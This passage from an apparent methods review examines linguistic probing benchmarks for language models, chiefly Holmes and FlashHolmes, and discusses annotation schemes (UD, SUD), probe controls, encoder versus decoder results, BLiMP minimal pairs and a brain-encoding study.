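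The dependency task shows how a corpus becomes a probing dataset. Suppose the treebank contained the sentence Holmes uses for illustration, "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air." A program turns each link in the sentence's tree into an example consisting of the two words, the sentence they occur in, and the label to predict. The table shows four of these examples, along with the heads that SUD would give the same words.

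| Word | Head in UD | Label in UD | Head in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| cucumber | hurled | Subject of a passive verb | was |
| was | hurled | Passive auxiliary | None (root) |
| into | air | Case marker | hurled |
| air | hurled | Oblique phrase | into |

The probe receives the last layer's vectors for the two words and predicts the label.

This conversion removes most of the tree. The probe is given "air" and "hurled" as a linked pair, so the task never requires choosing between "hurled" and some other head. The probe is also never given pairs that UD leaves unlinked. If Holmes had used SUD instead, the links from "hurled" to "cucumber" and to "air" would have disappeared, and the other two pairs would have remained with head and dependent swapped. Equal scores on the two versions would therefore not mean the same thing.

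Readers can easily lose track of which annotation scheme a shared test set uses. The Holmes paper says that the dataset uses UD, but its example labels the relation between "into" and "air" as "pobj" (object of a preposition), which comes from Stanford Dependencies, where "into" is the head. The example may be only an illustration, but a reader who relied on it would be wrong about which analysis the probe learns.

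### The probe, its controls and the results

Waldis and colleagues used a linear probe on the last layer of 59 models and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. Where a dataset had no official split, they trained on 70 per cent of it, tuned on 10 and tested on 20. They scored most tasks by macro F1, which averages results across labels and so gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The choice of metric alone makes a large difference. Tasks with many labels, such as part-of-speech tagging, averaged around 0.3, whereas studies that report the share of words tagged correctly usually find over 90 per cent.

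To compare models, the paper uses the mean winning rate, the percentage of comparisons with other models that a model wins. It also includes two controls. Selectivity, the drop in score when random labels replace the real ones, averaged 0.31 for the smaller models on which the researchers measured it. The other control is compression,

$$I = \frac{n\log_2 K}{\text{mdl}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of possible labels and mdl is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help. For 1,000 examples with two possible labels, the top of the fraction is 1,000 bits. The average compression of 1.9 would mean that the probe reduces this to about 526.

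The compression figure is hard to interpret on its own because the formula treats all labels as equally likely. If 90 per cent of the examples had the same label, the entropy would be 0.47 bits per example, and a probe that had learned only this proportion could reach a compression of about 2.1. Like selectivity, compression does not test the labels themselves.

No model was best at everything, although FLAN-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, came first overall. Probes did better on morphology and syntax than on the other types. In two model families, scores rose with size, and those for morphology and syntax jumped at around half a billion parameters in one family and a billion in the other. On average across 11 comparisons, training a model to follow instructions raised its winning rate by 10 per cent for morphology and 5 per cent for syntax, but lowered it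 by 3 per cent for semantics.

Encoders, such as BERT, also did much better than decoders, such as GPT-2. An encoder uses the words on both sides of a token, while a decoder uses only those before it. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, encoders had a winning rate of 52 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for decoders. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did not match BERT at tagging the most common words. Waldis and colleagues attribute this to the missing context after the token.

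Probing only the last layer may also have put decoders at a disadvantage. A decoder uses its last layer to predict the next word, so its vector for "the" may contain more information about the coming noun than about "the". Tenney and colleagues gained one to three points on average by letting the probe mix the layers of BERT and GPT instead of using the top one. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, the 56 probing studies that compared locations most often found syntax easiest to recover in the middle layers. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that probing the last layer gives only a partial view of a model. Repeating the comparison with each model's best layer would show how much of the gap remains.

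Different methods can disagree even when they use the same dataset. Waldis and colleagues compared their probe results on BLiMP sentences with results from a benchmark that prompts models to choose the better sentence. The two rankings of 40 models had a correlation of 0.05. Most of the prompted results were below chance, so the prompts were probably at fault, but a study using only one method would have ranked the models quite differently from a study using only the other.

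### FlashHolmes and a study of the brain

Running Holmes on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about eight days on its developers' hardware, six to compute the vectors and two to train the probes. FlashHolmes cuts the computation to about 3 per cent by leaving out the 18 datasets that need a licence and training on one thirty-second of the remaining training examples. Models usually move by no more than one or two places in the ranking.

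Probes trained on so little data may not measure quite the same thing as probes trained on the full set. A BLiMP dataset has 2,000 sentences, of which 1,400 would normally be for training, and one thirty-second of that is about 44. A probe can succeed with 44 examples only if the property is very easy to extract, whereas one trained on 1,400 can pick up weaker traces. The similar rankings suggest that this matters little for comparing models, but scores from the two versions should not appear side by side.

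In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used FlashHolmes to ask whether models that do better on linguistic probes also predict brain activity better. They took brain scans of nine people listening to stories and trained a regression to predict the activity from a language model's vectors. They tested models from three families, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, along with compressed copies that store the parameters less precisely.

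Models with three billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as models with 14 billion. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion predicted it less well but scored about as well as the larger models on the probing tasks, which suggests that probe scores and brain prediction can differ. Oota and colleagues also report that compression hurts performance on discourse, syntax and morphology without much effect on brain prediction. The evidence for this is weaker, because in their detailed results two of the three methods of reducing precision largely preserved both kinds of score, and the third tended to lower both.

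Even that evidence depends on what the probe scores measure. Oota and colleagues averaged the tasks within each of the five types, so their syntax score presumably includes sentence length. They list 208 tasks, the total for the full Holmes, but FlashHolmes has 18 fewer datasets, so it is not certain which tasks they averaged. They also used each model's best layer for predicting brain activity. If they followed Holmes and probed the last layer, the probe scores and the brain prediction scores describe different parts of the model.

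Holmes reuses Conneau's tasks on tree depth, top constituents and tense. Unless FlashHolmes dropped those tasks, the study's 2026 comparison between language models and the brain relied partly on labels from a 2017 parser, about 15 per cent of which were wrong.

### Sentence pairs without a probe

Researchers can avoid training a probe by using the sentence pairs in *BLiMP*, which Warstadt and colleagues released in 2020. It has 67 datasets of 1,000 pairs each. One pair is "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The test compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences, so it uses no classifier that could learn the categories from labels.

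The pairs still depend on decisions by linguists, who wrote the templates that a program used to generate them. People agreed with the intended answer in 96.4 per cent of cases, which is good evidence that most of the contrasts are real, though it does not show that they are the most important ones in English. A phenomenon fits this format only if a small change makes a sentence ungrammatical. BLiMP's ellipsis datasets, for example, test only the omission of part of a noun phrase, as in "Stacey cleans a few". *The Grammar of Transformers* reports that several models match or beat people on these datasets, but suggests that the violations may be easy to detect.

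Holmes instead splits the same pairs into single sentences and trains a probe to label each one as acceptable or not. Since the training and test sentences come from the same template, the probe could learn a pattern specific to that template. For example, it could separate "Which bikes is John fixing?" from "Which is John fixing bikes?" just by detecting a noun after "which". Random control labels would not expose this shortcut, because the pattern would not help predict them. Testing on a different template, as in the earlier studies of grammaticality probes, would be a better check.

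Some researchers combine minimal pairs with other measures. For instance, *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) also assessed the acceptability of text the model generated at different stages of training.

### Shared labels and annotation bias

Most researchers still use their own materials. *The Grammar of Transformers* covers 337 articles, of which only 42 used a benchmark. Of these, 29 used BLiMP, 11 used CoLA, three used SyntaxGym and one used Holmes, with some using more than one. The count probably understates how much data researchers share, because it does not list edge probing or Conneau's tasks, which many probing studies have reused.

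A common benchmark is also of limited use if researchers report only an average. Of the 25 papers from which the reviewers collected BLiMP scores, 11 gave results for each category. Readers of the other 14 cannot tell whether a model that scored 80 per cent was weak on agreement or on questions.

Shared test sets help with one kind of bias. When each group picks its own dataset, it can choose one on which its model or method happens to do well, even unintentionally. A fixed collection makes that harder. A large collection also reveals neglected topics, as the review behind Holmes did, and gives researchers data for studying them. They can probe for negation, for example, without first assembling a corpus.

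A shared test set can hide the choice of annotation scheme. A researcher who runs Holmes does not choose UD or PropBank and may not know that the benchmark uses them. If hundreds of models have scores on the same labels, switching to another scheme means giving up the comparison with all of them. Agreement between studies also becomes weaker evidence, because ten papers that recover UD labels from the same treebank in ten different models have still tested UD's categories only once.

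Annotating the same sentences under several schemes would address part of this problem, because it would test whether probing results carry over to another theory without also changing the text. For rhetorical structure, Holmes instead repeats seven tasks on two corpora that follow the same theory, which shows whether results carry over to other texts.

For some properties, this would take little work. The SUD project's software could convert the EWT trees that Holmes uses for dependency labels, and researchers could then rank the 59 models separately by UD and SUD scores. Users could rely on either ranking if the two were nearly identical. Otherwise, anyone claiming that one model represents syntax better than another would have to name the scheme. Holmes may already contain the data for a similar test on word classes. Two of its three part-of-speech datasets have the names that UD treebanks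 use for their universal and language-specific tags, but the paper's analysis of common words pools all three.

In 2025, Alzetta and colleagues published *Parallel Trees*, a resource with aligned dependency and phrase-structure analyses. Semantic roles are harder to align. Kuznetsov and Gurevych kept only the verbs whose roles matched unambiguously, and including the rest would require new manual annotation.

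A benchmark should also score the extra versions separately. If it added SUD to its average, dependency structure would count twice, much as the semantic properties of participants may already count 20 times in Holmes.

Comparing parallel schemes can show where linguists disagree, but not a distinction that every scheme omits. Neither UD nor the Penn Treebank has a tag for small numbers, so comparing the two would not reveal the grouping that Michael and colleagues found. A benchmark could still use the same corpora to look for such distinctions by hiding the detailed named entity types during training, as Michael and colleagues did, and reporting which groups emerge.
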